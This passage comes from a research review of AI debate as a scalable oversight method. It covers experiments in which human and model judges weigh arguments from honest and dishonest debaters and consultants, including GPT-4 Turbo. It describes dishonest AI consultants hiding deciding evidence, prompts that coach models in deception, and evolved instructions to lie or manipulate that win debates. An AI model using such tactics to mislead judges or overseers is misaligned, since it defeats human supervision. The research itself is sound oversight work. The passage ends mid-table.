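Parrish and colleagues rated every type of argument above 7 out of 10 on average, so the writers were not obviously weak. However, they were rating material from their own experiment, and the scale measured whether the rater could think of a better argument, not whether the argument would help a judge find the truth. Khan and colleagues found that when human judges went wrong in debates between models, the most common cause was a weak argument from the honest side, usually with badly chosen quotations. Even a competent writer on the honest side will not help the judge enough if they miss the passage that decides the question.

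The bonuses may also have given wrong answers an advantage. In the first study, a writer earned 10 cents for each judge their argument persuaded to choose the correct answer, and 50 cents for each judge it persuaded to choose an incorrect one. In the second, the amounts were 20 and 75 cents. Parrish and colleagues paid more for winning with a wrong answer because it is harder. They didn't tell writers in the first study which answers were correct, but the writers had just read the story and would usually know. Extra time spent on a false argument therefore paid better than extra time spent on a true one. Neither study varied the bonuses, so the size of any effect is unknown.

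Some of the questions may have been unsuitable for any short debate. Parrish and colleagues noticed that when a question asked about something like a story's mood, both answers could be partly right and the two sides seemed about equally convincing. Beth Barnes, who had run debates about a short story at OpenAI, wrote in the comments on Bowman's post that people often can't say why they think a text implies something. The impression may come from style and word choice, or from many small hints that prove nothing individually, so an honest debater can be right and still have no quotation that shows it. Ambiguity can't fully explain why the debates didn't help, because readers with unlimited time get about 90% of QuALITY's questions right.

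### Changing everything at once

The same group later ran longer debates between people, and Michael and colleagues reported that these did help judges. The new design differed from the earlier ones on almost every point just discussed.

| | One-turn study | Two-turn study | Later human debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge could read of the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to 5 minutes per verdict | Only what the debaters quoted, with no time limit |
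| Rounds | One | Two | As many as the judge wanted |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
| Who argued | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly members of a university debate team |
| Reward for arguing | Higher bonus for winning with a wrong answer | Higher bonus for winning with a wrong answer | Same scoring rule for both sides |
| Comparison | Snippets without arguments | Snippets without arguments | Consultancy |

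Michael and colleagues also filtered the questions more strictly, keeping only those that every untimed reader had answered correctly and that required more than a sentence or two of context. Their participants had far more practice. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described students coming in for several hours a week over several months and discussing at length how to debate carefully.

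With so many changes, the better result can't be credited to any one of them. Hiding the story might have been enough without the questions or the extra rounds. Some changes may also work only in combination, since a judge's question is useless unless someone can answer it in a later round. Michael and colleagues say that their accuracy figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.

The studies also used different comparisons, which makes the contrast even harder to interpret. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments with snippets that writers for both sides had selected, so judges in their comparison group already had much of the evidence a debate would bring out. Debate could beat consultancy, which has a single adviser, and still add nothing to a good set of quotations from both sides. An experiment could separate these possibilities by reusing the 2022 arguments with the story hidden,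 giving some judges only the snippets and others the snippets and arguments. If the arguments helped, access to the story would probably explain why they had failed before. If they still didn't help, later experiments could vary the number of rounds and the judge's questions separately.

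## Human debaters and human consultants at New York University

In February 2023, the New York University group began the longer debates that did help judges. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. By August they had completed 413 sessions, some with OpenAI's GPT-4 arguing in place of a person. Michael and colleagues found that judges were right in 84% of the debates between people and 74% of the consultancies with a human consultant.

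### How a session ran

A debate went through these steps:

1. The judge read the question and the two answers, and gave each answer a probability.
2. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. A statement could have 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotation. The software highlighted text copied from the story, so the judge knew it was genuine.
3. The judge read both statements, updated the probabilities and wrote questions or comments. The debaters could see all of this.
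4. The judge either stopped, which made the current probabilities final, or asked for another round. In later rounds debater A wrote first and debater B could reply.
5. After the judge stopped, everyone learned the correct answer and filled in a survey.

As in OpenAI's debates, both debaters gave their opening speeches simultaneously, so neither could frame the question first. This also made the dishonest debater invent an account of the story before seeing the honest debater's. In later rounds the judge still received both speeches together, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed who they were.

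Consultancy worked the same way, but with one consultant, who could write and quote twice as much per round. The judge knew which answer the consultant was defending, but not whether it was correct. A dishonest consultant couldn't just refuse to answer questions, because the judge would have taken that as a sign of lying.

### Scoring the judge

Judges earned an hourly wage whatever their verdicts, but a leaderboard ranked them by their average score:

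judge's score = log₂(probability on the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge chose to continue)

Scores are always negative, and closer to zero is better. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops there scores log₂ 0.5, which is −1.

Two sessions about the story "The Cool War" show how the score works. Pashkov, a Russian spy, sells weapons to two Cubans, and the judge must decide why. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. In the debate, the dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favours disturbances near the United States. The honest debater quoted a later passage in which he leaves the Cubans' ammunition invoice in a stolen car. The judge's probability for the correct answer went from 50% to 30%, then 60%, then 99%. The judge continued three times,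 so the score was log₂ 0.99 − 0.15, or about −0.16.

In the consultancy, a consultant defended the wrong answer to another judge. This judge read that Pashkov had pocketed the invoice, but the consultant never quoted the line about the car. When asked what could be said for the other answer, the consultant mentioned that the Cubans were later arrested with a cache of arms, and said it would be a tough sell. After eleven rounds the judge suspected that the consultant was hiding evidence, but still assigned the correct answer a probability of only 40%. The score was log₂ 0.4 − 0.55, or about −1.87.

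Like the scoring rule in OpenAI's physics debates, the logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily, so judges score best by reporting their true confidence. The penalty for each round stops judges from continuing until the debaters have quoted the whole story. It is small enough that going from 90% to 92% sure would offset the penalty for one more round.

Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge finally assigned to their answer. Michael and colleagues didn't deduct points from debaters for each round, because a penalty would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to argue badly and lose sooner.

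### Accuracy, length and confidence

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quotation per round, out of 500 characters | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

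The difference between human debate and human consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The percentages correspond to 24 wrong verdicts in the debates and 25 in the consultancies. If judges had got one more consultancy right, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.07. The margin of error on the ten-point difference is about ten points either way, so debate's real advantage could be from almost nothing to about 20 points.

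Perfect accuracy was probably impossible because some questions were faulty. When surveyed, the debaters called the official answer fully arguable 10% of the time and more wrong than right 3% of the time. From this, Michael and colleagues estimated that even an expert would match the answer key only about 92.5% of the time. One question asked for the specialities of two doctors in a story, and neither option was right. The dishonest debater pointed this out and argued about what the question writer must have been thinking.

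Michael and colleagues report that debates were 68% as long as consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds. Debaters wrote more per round than consultants did (1,319 characters against 1,004), so multiplying these averages by the number of rounds makes debates only about a tenth shorter in text. Debaters also quoted less of the story, 3.5% on average against 5.8% for consultants. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants needed more quotations because the judge had no other reason to believe them, whereas in a debate a claim gains some credibility if the opponent can't refute it.

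Judges' confidence was also more accurate in debates than in consultancies. To measure calibration error, Michael and colleagues grouped final verdicts into ten-point bands of confidence, then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The average gap was 11 percentage points for human debate and 17 for human consultancy. In every condition, judges were overconfident when they were more than 90% sure. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

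These confident mistakes explain the poor average scores. Human debate averaged slightly above −1, but the other three conditions averaged below it, so judges in those conditions would have scored better by answering 50% at the start and stopping. In human consultancies this is true even without the penalty for rounds. Judges there picked the right answer 74% of the time, but still scored poorly because they lost more from confident mistakes than they gained from correct answers.

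Some judges were far better than others. The top half were right in at least 90% of the human debates they judged, and the top two, both researchers on the project, were right in all 36 they judged between them. The other judges were right in 94 of 118 debates, or 80%, compared with 84% for all judges. Removing the best performers lowers any average, so the 80% figure is biased against debate, but it shows how much two people who knew the experiment unusually well raised the overall result.

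### GPT-4 as debater and consultant

When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges did about equally well in debates and consultancies, and neither result differed significantly from those with human debaters or human consultants. GPT-4 was a weak debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates was text it had already quoted, compared with 3% for people. In its debate about "The Cool War", both sides kept returning to the line about disturbances near the United States. The judge wrote "circular at this point" and ended the debate after assigning a probability of only 65% to the correct answer.

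GPT-4 was also worse at lying than people were, which made consultancy look safer than it did with human consultants. Accuracy in consultancy is an average over sessions with honest and dishonest consultants. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with only 13% for dishonest GPT-4 consultants. Judges did worse when GPT-4 was honest, getting 74% right. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who caught GPT-4 in a clumsy lie could be confident it was dishonest, but judges who caught no lie could never be sure there wasn't one.

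If dishonest GPT-4 consultants had been as persuasive as dishonest human ones and nothing else had changed, judges would have been right about 74% of the time with honest GPT-4 consultants and 60% with dishonest ones, an average of 67%. Accuracy would then have been 11 points lower with GPT-4 consultancy than with GPT-4 debate, instead of 2 points higher. The gap might have been smaller, because a more persuasive model would probably also have done better when honest, and its debates would have changed too.

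GPT-4's training may have caused some of this. Developers train chat models to be helpful and honest, which prepares them poorly for defending a falsehood. Judges learned to exploit this by asking GPT-4 to summarise the whole story or to make the case for the other answer, and its replies often revealed that it was defending the wrong answer. The lack of a difference is therefore weak evidence about how debate would compare with consultancy if the model were good at lying. Michael and colleagues add that they may not have found the prompts that would produce GPT-4's best arguments.

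### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged what had gone wrong. A session could have several tags. The table shows counts for the main problems, calculated from their percentages.

| Problem | In 24 wrong debates | In 25 wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | Not applicable | 13 |
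| Honest side left out important evidence | 11 | 5 |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 9 | 5 |
| Dishonest side played to a mistaken intuition | 7 | 6 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 6 | 2 |
| Honest side didn't respond to the opponent | 5 | 0 |
| Judge stopped right after changing sides | 2 | 1 |

Half of the consultancy mistakes resemble the one about Pashkov's invoice, where the consultant did not want the judge to see the deciding line. A persistent judge could sometimes get it anyway. In a story called "Muck Man", doctors turn people into "changelings" by altering their bodies to suit other planets, and the question asks what people mainly gain from this. The consultant argued for superhuman powers and quoted only the start of a phrase about the advantages of changeling bodies. The judge kept asking for the words that came next, and learned from them that hardly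 anyone wanted to become a changeling and that a law let convicts earn their freedom by doing so. After nine rounds, the judge gave a 90% probability to the correct answer, efficient labour and shorter prison sentences.

Judges later shared tactics of this kind in feedback sessions, such as asking for passages by line number, even at random, from parts of the story the consultant had avoided. Michael and colleagues expect such questioning to work less well when there is more evidence or the consultant is better at hiding it. For example, it would be much harder for a judge to guess which parts of a whole scientific literature a consultant had left out than to request missing lines from a short story.

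The mistakes in debate look easier to fix. In one debate, the judge admitted that they didn't normally decide after a single round, but did so anyway and gave the wrong answer a 70% probability. Michael and colleagues propose making judges wait for another round after the opening statements and after any change of mind. If this rule had corrected all eight debates in which judges stopped too soon, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%.

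Samuel Bowman, one of the paper's authors, was less hopeful in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. After months of practice and discussion, judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6 or 7% of the questions, and Bowman saw no easy way to make the method really robust. A supervisor can't filter out these confident mistakes by setting aside the verdicts the judge is unsure of.

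Michael and colleagues tagged only sessions that went wrong, which weakens the tags as evidence. Honest debaters may have left out important evidence just as often in debates they won. If so, the 11 cases don't show that better honest debaters would have changed the verdicts. The taggers also knew how each session had ended, and some had taken part as debaters or judges.

### What would happen with better debaters

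Michael and colleagues concluded from these results that debate should improve as debaters become more skilled, while consultancy should get worse. Accuracy was higher with human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters (84% versus 78%), but lower with human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants (74% versus 80%). The error analysis suggests this would happen because more skilled honest debaters would overlook less evidence and more skilled dishonest consultants would hide more.

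This matters because future AI systems will presumably argue better than current ones. If the pattern holds, a method that only matches consultancy today could be much safer later. But the data support the pattern only weakly. Neither the six-point rise nor the six-point fall is statistically significant. Debate's advantage over consultancy was about 12 points larger with people than with GPT-4, but the margin of error on that difference is about 16 points, by a rough calculation from the reported percentages.

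Even with more sessions, comparing two levels of skill couldn't show whether accuracy keeps rising, levels off or eventually falls as debaters become more skilled. People and GPT-4 also differ in more than skill. GPT-4 repeated itself, had been trained not to lie, and responded to tricks that wouldn't work on a student debater. Any of these differences could have affected the results, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a more skilled debater of the same kind would do. Khan and colleagues later tested the effect of skill more directly by comparing many language-model debaters of different strengths.

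Greater skill would help the dishonest debater too. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed a strong dishonest strategy, or given up on one too early. They couldn't check for this by rereading the transcripts, because they would have had to invent a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

### Limits of the design

Debates between people began in February, consultancies in June and GPT-4 sessions in July, and the group of participants changed as students came and went. By June the judges had months of practice, which could have helped them in consultancies. But that practice was in debates, and they were still learning how to question a lone consultant during the consultancies. The timing could therefore have biased the comparison towards either debate or consultancy. A cleaner comparison would use only debates from the same months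 as the consultancies, or assign each question to a condition at random.

Michael and colleagues checked whether differences between judges could explain the result by fitting a statistical model that allows some judges to be better than others, both overall and in particular conditions. Human debate still outperformed human consultancy, with a p-value of 0.0487. The model doesn't adjust for who was arguing, and with 19 people, a few excellent or careless debaters could have affected the result. Many sessions also shared a story, and some shared a question, so they weren't fully independent. They found little sign that particular stories or questions determined the verdicts, but most questions had only one or two sessions, which is too few to tell.

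In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a debater caught lying should automatically lose. Michael and colleagues instead told judges only to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, since even an honest debater could misread a story. In practice, judges usually turned against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. At least one debater arguing for the correct answer lied on purpose and lost after the opponent pointed it out.

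The questions also did not test debate where it is most likely to fail. Judges began with no strong opinion, and a short quotation could often settle a dispute about what happened in the story. Michael and colleagues saw few of the obfuscated arguments that had been a problem in OpenAI's physics debates, but such arguments depend on long chains of reasoning that nobody can check against a text. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael called the result evidence for using debate on hard tasks once models argue well enough, but cautioned that it came from only one domain.

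## More persuasive language models and more accurate judges

Michael and colleagues predicted that better debaters would help judges and better consultants would mislead them, but they had only two levels of skill to compare. Between November 2023 and January 2024, Khan and colleagues tested the prediction with twenty language-model debaters of different strengths. Judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters and less accurate with more persuasive consultants. The paper won a best paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

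The strongest debater was GPT-4 Turbo, and the others were versions of Claude 2.1, Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Current models are far more capable than any of these, so the findings about which models could judge a debate or lie well in one may no longer hold.

### Three rounds and a quote checker

Each debate lasted three rounds. Khan and colleagues prompted the debaters to argue their case in the first round, attack their opponent's argument in the second and answer criticism in the third. In every round, both debaters planned in a private scratchpad that the judge never saw and then wrote simultaneously.

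The two debaters had the same prompt apart from the answer they were defending. When Khan and colleagues gave the dishonest debater tips on deception, judge accuracy went up, usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer, as chat models often did. If a debater always concedes when it is wrong, judge accuracy is 100%, but that doesn't show whether the judge could resist a determined liar. Khan and colleagues therefore chose prompts that made debaters win more often rather than ones that made the judge more accurate.

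Debaters marked their quotations, and the software looked for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge was told to trust only quotations labelled as verified. A verified quotation could still be misleading, since the software checked only that the words appeared in the story.

When Khan and colleagues had debaters aim for 100, 200 or 300 words, longer arguments won more often with GPT-4 Turbo, the main model judge. They settled on a target of 100 words and rejected arguments shorter than 70 or longer than 150. Consultants could write twice as much, so a full transcript had at most 900 words under either protocol.

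Model judges also tended to favour the answer in a particular position. Khan and colleagues had them read every transcript twice, swapping answers A and B and their debaters the second time, and averaged the results. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the strongest position bias, while people reading the same debates had very little.

### Measuring persuasiveness without an answer key

A debater's win rate depends on which answers it has to defend, because some are easier to defend than others. In each match, two debaters therefore argued over the same questions twice, swapping sides in between, and their win rates were averaged across the two rounds. The debater that won more than half the time was the more persuasive, and this could be measured without knowing which answers were correct.

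To compare all twenty debaters without playing every possible match, Khan and colleagues ran a four-round tournament with 291 questions, pairing debaters that had similar records. They then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare people who have never met. The ratings predict win rates by this formula:

expected win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of debater 2 − rating of debater 1) / 400))

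Khan and colleagues used a computer to find the ratings that best predicted the observed win rates. Only differences between ratings matter, so they set plain Claude 2.1 at zero. Averaged over three model judges, their best version of GPT-4 Turbo rated 141 and their best version of GPT-3.5 Turbo rated −60. The exponent for a match between them is (−60 − 141) / 400, or about −0.50, so GPT-4 Turbo should win about 1 / (1 + 10^−0.50), or 76%, of the time.

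Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive in two ways without training them. In the first, called best-of-N, a debater wrote up to 32 versions of its argument, and GPT-4 Turbo, which could not see the story, scored each one. GPT-4 Turbo read each version next to a dummy reply that only asserted the opposite answer, and the score was the probability it gave to the debater's answer. The highest-scoring version went into the debate.

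The second method was critique-and-refinement. A critic that could read the story wrote up to 16 criticisms of a draft, a scoring model chose the most helpful, and the debater revised the draft. This worked less well than best-of-N for the same number of model calls. A critic's demands sometimes led a dishonest debater to concede, because it could not meet them honestly.

The choice of model mattered more than either method. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo beat its plain version 77% of the time when it used the best of 16 arguments. When GPT-4 Turbo was the debater, the best of 16 beat the best of 4 only 53% of the time, and going from 16 to 32 gave no further improvement.

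### Accuracy with human and model judges

Khan and colleagues selected 21 paid workers from 30 recruits as human judges, keeping those who explained their verdicts well and agreed with the other judges. They did not select for accuracy, because a developer supervising a stronger system would have no correct answers to check the judges against. In the main experiment, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 QuALITY questions. GPT-4 Turbo was both debater and consultant, with best-of-16 selection throughout.

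| Judge | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between a GPT-4 Turbo judge that guessed and one that read the story, while consultancy closed about an eighth. On a larger set of 400 questions, every model judge was also more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

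The difference between debate and consultancy was significant for people who only read transcripts (p = 0.001) and narrowly significant for people who could ask questions (p = 0.048). The 60% for direct answering came from a separate experiment with 24 questions, because nobody could fairly judge the same question twice. The gain of 28 points over direct answering therefore partly reflects the change of questions. That change is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since accuracy in debates where the judge asked no questions stayed between 86% and 92% across several batches of questions while Khan and colleagues were still adjusting prompts and debaters.

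Dan Valentine, a co-author, wrote after publication that debate helped only slightly when Claude 2.1 was the judge and had no clear effect with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Valentine concluded that a judge needed to be about as capable as GPT-4. The team also had GPT-4 judge the transcripts from Michael and colleagues' study of human debaters and consultants, and it was again more accurate on debates than on consultancies. Those debaters were writing for a human judge, however, and Valentine would not have been surprised if people who knew their judge was a model had found strange ways to fool it.

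### Stronger debaters and stronger consultants

A rise in persuasiveness doesn't have to make judges more accurate. A debater might improve equally at defending right and wrong answers, and then its rating would rise while the judge's accuracy stayed the same. To see whether this happened, Khan and colleagues used the answer key to give each debater two more ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending incorrect ones. When a model debates a copy of itself, the formula predicts the judge's accuracy from the gap between them:

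expected judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((incorrect-answer rating − correct-answer rating) / 400))

The judge is right half the time when there is no gap and 76% of the time when the gap is 200 points.

Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debater had a higher tournament rating. The trend also appeared when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the debates, although the scoring model had selected arguments to persuade GPT-4 Turbo. Accuracy was lower and the trend was weaker when the scoring model did not match the judge but was an earlier form of GPT-4 without chat training.

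Much of the spread in ratings came from differences between models. GPT-4 Turbo was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at both reading and persuading, and it quoted more reliably. Stronger debaters generally used more and longer verified quotations. The correlation may therefore partly reflect that judges do better when debaters understand the story and quote it correctly. That would still support debate, but it is a narrower finding than that persuasiveness itself leads to the truth.

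People also judged less accurately with weaker debaters than with GPT-4 Turbo. Khan and colleagues had them judge debates between copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo and between copies of Claude 2.1, which had a rating of 79. Accuracy was about the same for these two models, even though their ratings differed by 139 points. Khan and colleagues inferred that different things persuade people and models. A rating from a model judge is therefore only a rough guide to how a debater will do with people.

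The trend reversed with consultants. Best-of-N made them more convincing overall, but it helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, and judge accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that chat training had already made the models good at defending correct answers and bad at defending incorrect ones, which left selection more room to improve arguments for the incorrect ones. Part of the decline follows from the setup, since a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer is correct only half the time. Khan and colleagues included this 50% accuracy as a data point when they fitted a line to their results, so the slope isn't based only on measurements.

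Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, later found the same link between ratings and accuracy using a different model, Qwen 2.5, also on QuALITY. They evolved the debaters' instructions over 20 generations, keeping those that won, instead of selecting among arguments. In one run with the smallest model, ratings and judge accuracy had a correlation of 0.89. However, that run used only ten questions, and they deliberately kept one group of instructions bad, with starting points such as "You use incoherent arguments". A few very weak debaters can produce a high correlation by themselves. In a run with 100 questions, instructions to lie, manipulate or invent data overtook instructions to argue rationally and ended with the highest average rating.

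### How far to trust a confident judge

Human judges stated their confidence in steps of five percentage points, up to 95%. They tended to be underconfident in debates, whereas Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident when nearly certain. The 95% limit may explain some of the difference, since it prevented judges from claiming to be certain.

A supervisor could use this confidence to discard doubtful verdicts. In debates where judges did not question the debaters, discarding every verdict below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. At every cut-off, the remaining verdicts were more accurate in debate than in consultancy.

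Accuracy in debate also rose, from 88% to between 95% and 98%, when Khan and colleagues combined up to six people's verdicts on a question, giving more weight to confident ones. Each judge had read a newly generated debate on the question, so the improvement could come from cancelling out the judges' mistakes or from giving the honest side several chances to find the right quotation.

Model judges were overconfident under every protocol. GPT-4 Turbo was more than 98% confident, yet it sometimes changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments raised its accuracy by about four points in debates but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancies.

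### What the quotations contributed

Khan and colleagues removed parts of the debates to see which parts the judge needed. When the judge saw arguments but no quotations, accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy, because dishonest participants could lie more easily. The judge did best with quotations alone. They still kept the arguments in their main experiments, because a list of quotations is unnatural for a person to judge. The human judges relied on quotations too, and 81% of the 16 who answered a survey said that quotations mostly decided their verdicts.

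Labelling quotations as verified or unverified helps only if the judge takes the labels into account. GPT-4 Turbo believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones until Khan and colleagues rewrote its instructions. After that, its accuracy dropped when they relabelled the honest debater's genuine quotations as unverified, but stayed high when they relabelled the dishonest debater's.

These results support the objection that quotations do most of the work and argument very little. The mistakes in the human experiment point the same way. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the question. By comparison, 26% of the wrong verdicts involved an honest debater who hadn't answered the opponent properly. (A verdict could have several causes.)

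But quotations alone can't explain why debate did better than consultancy, because consultants could quote the story too. In 74% of the consultancies that people judged wrongly, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Debate gives the opposing debater a reason to look for evidence that the other side leaves out. Khan and colleagues didn't test whether a search tool would have done as well as debate.

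Khan et al. accept that their results depend on verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell that the story was false. They expect that debates in other fields will need an equivalent to be useful, such as experimental data in physics or simulators in mathematics. They leave open whether debate would still work when the evidence is a whole scientific literature, or when a model knows something that it can't cite.

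### More rounds and more questions

Khan and colleagues used three rounds because that was the fewest in which each debater could criticise its opponent and answer criticism. When they extended debates to six rounds, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy as judge held up, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell noticeably after the second round. They took this as a sign that dishonest debaters became more persuasive over time. However, their scoring model, also GPT-4 Turbo, rated the dishonest debater's arguments less convincing with every round. It rated them against a dummy reply, so the two findings may not conflict, but the effect of longer debates remains unclear.

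Judges in consultancy became more accurate with more rounds. Both honest and dishonest consultants became less persuasive, and accuracy rose because the drop for dishonest consultants had the larger effect. Khan and colleagues think asking questions may have made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant.

Model judges were less accurate when they could question the debaters. Human judges were equally accurate with or without questions, which surprised Khan and colleagues, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever seems most doubtful. The debaters may have been the limitation, because a good question doesn't help if the debater can't find the right quotation.

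### Selection, training and models that lie badly

A reader of the paper's announcement had expected "more persuasive" to mean that the team had trained models against the judge, and thought the finding would generalise much less without such training. Valentine agreed that this was an important limitation, but considered best-of-N a reasonable approximation of a moderate amount of reinforcement learning. Valentine added that real training would apply far more pressure and produce a wider range of ratings.

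The best of 16 arguments is one that the original model would write about once in 16 attempts. Selecting it can show whether the model's more persuasive ordinary arguments help judges find the truth, but not what would happen if training led the model to a trick that it would otherwise use once in a million attempts and that fools the judge every time. Arnesen and colleagues later trained debaters to win and found that judge accuracy rose by four points, but their result also covers only the amount of training they used.

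The debaters' honesty raises a separate doubt. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that chat training inclined their models towards the truth, and that debate might not work with deceptive models. Correct answers may have had an advantage because truth is easier to defend, as Irving and colleagues hoped in 2018, or just because these models were bad at arguing for false answers. Choosing prompts that reduced concessions makes the second explanation less likely, but doesn't rule it out, because a model can argue weakly for a false answer without conceding.

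Khan and colleagues also had less success when they didn't hide the evidence. In earlier experiments, GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten standard tests and did worse than a single model answering alone on all of them except TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't help the weaker Claude 2 either, and Khan and colleagues suspected that it couldn't weigh the arguments well enough. Valentine considered these failures weak evidence, since the team had spent only a few weeks on them before switching to QuALITY. But Valentine said it would count against debate if a GPT-4 judge gained nothing from more capable debaters on tasks where those debaters, working alone, did much better than GPT-4.

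Each question had one answer that readers agreed was right. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the findings might not carry over to complicated or ambiguous questions.

### A replication for sixty dollars

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Anthony Fleming reran a small version of the experiment using the original code. GPT-4 Turbo played every role, without best-of-N selection, on 40 questions per condition. The run took about four hours and cost around $60.

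| Condition | Correct verdicts out of 40 | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 16 | 40% |
| Honest consultant | 39 | 97.5% |
| Dishonest consultant | 13 | 32.5% |
| Debate | 33 | 82.5% |
| Debate with questions from the judge | 30 | 75% |
| Judge reads the story | 34 | 85% |

With consultancy, the judge was right 39 times out of 40 when the consultant was honest but only 13 times out of 40 when the consultant was dishonest, which is why consultancy did so much worse than debate. Its average accuracy is therefore 65%, not the 57.5% Fleming gives, and debate's lead is 17.5 points instead of 25. With so few questions, the margin of error on that lead is roughly 14 points either way.

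The replication makes it unlikely that debate's gain over guessing was a fluke, or that it depended on choosing the best of 16 arguments. It can't show whether the gain holds for other models or other kinds of question, because it used the same code, debater model and dataset. Fleming suggests that questions from the judge may help only when debaters are more persuasive, but the two kinds of debate differed by only three verdicts, which could easily be due to chance.

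Fleming also didn't test whether more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate, since all the debaters were equally strong. Valentine said that this trend was the paper's main result and that the team had tested it only on QuALITY. Valentine added that it would be worth replicating on other datasets, even ones where debate didn't beat a judge working alone.

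## Weak judges and strong models across many kinds of task

Most of Khan and colleagues' evidence came from stories that the judge couldn't read. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate also helps when the judge sees everything the debaters see but is a weaker model. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the nine tasks, but on the six where nothing was hidden, debate gave little or no improvement over having the judge answer directly.

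### Nine tasks and four judges

Each task had 128 questions with two possible answers.

| Family | Dataset | What the judge had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden passages | QuALITY | What happened in a long story |
| Hidden passages | BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles |
| Hidden passages | GPQA with explanations | Very hard science questions, with an expert's explanation that only the debaters saw |
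| Mathematics and code | GSM8K | Which of two Python programs solves a school word problem |
| Logic | PrOntoQA | Which of two chains of reasoning follows from the stated premises |
| Science | GPQA | The same kind of science questions, without the explanation |
| General knowledge | MMLU | School and college questions in many subjects |
| General knowledge | TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions |
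| Images | MMMU | College-level questions about pictures |

For math word problems, such as how many hours a reader who takes 20 minutes to read 8 pages will need to read 120, Kenton and colleagues had Gemini Pro 1.0 write 32 programs per problem. They ran the programs and paired one that gave the right result with one that didn't. For logic problems, they made the wrong answer by negating statements in the correct reasoning. Where a dataset had several wrong options, they generally picked one at random. A random option is often easier to rule out than the tempting ones used in earlier QuALITY experiments, which helps a judge who answers alone.

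Kenton and colleagues used GPQA both with and without a hidden text to compare the two conditions on the same dataset. However, the hidden text explains why the correct answer is correct, and the dishonest debater has to find something in it to quote. This gives the honest debater a larger advantage than an ordinary story would.

Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. In each round, each debater wrote four versions of its argument and chose the one it rated most persuasive. Kenton and colleagues used four language models of varying strength as judges, and no humans. Gemma 7B, a small open model, was the weakest. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were better and roughly equal to each other, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters because it was the same model.

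### Accuracy in each family

Kenton and colleagues report the statistical significance of most differences rather than their size in percentage points. Each judge answered the same questions under every protocol, so the researchers could randomly swap the results for each question between two protocols, repeat this 10,000 times, and count how often the gap was as large as the real one. They pooled the five text tasks that had no hidden passage, so the tests can't be used to tell whether debate helped more with logic than with science, for example.

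Debate beat consultancy on the hidden passages and on the other text tasks. The evidence is weaker for images. The main text calls consultancy significantly worse than the other protocols, but the appendix says that the difference between debate and consultancy did not reach a low p-value there. Kenton and colleagues also consider consultancy a weak baseline, so direct answering is the harder test:

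| Judge | Hidden passages | Other text tasks | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse | Not tested |
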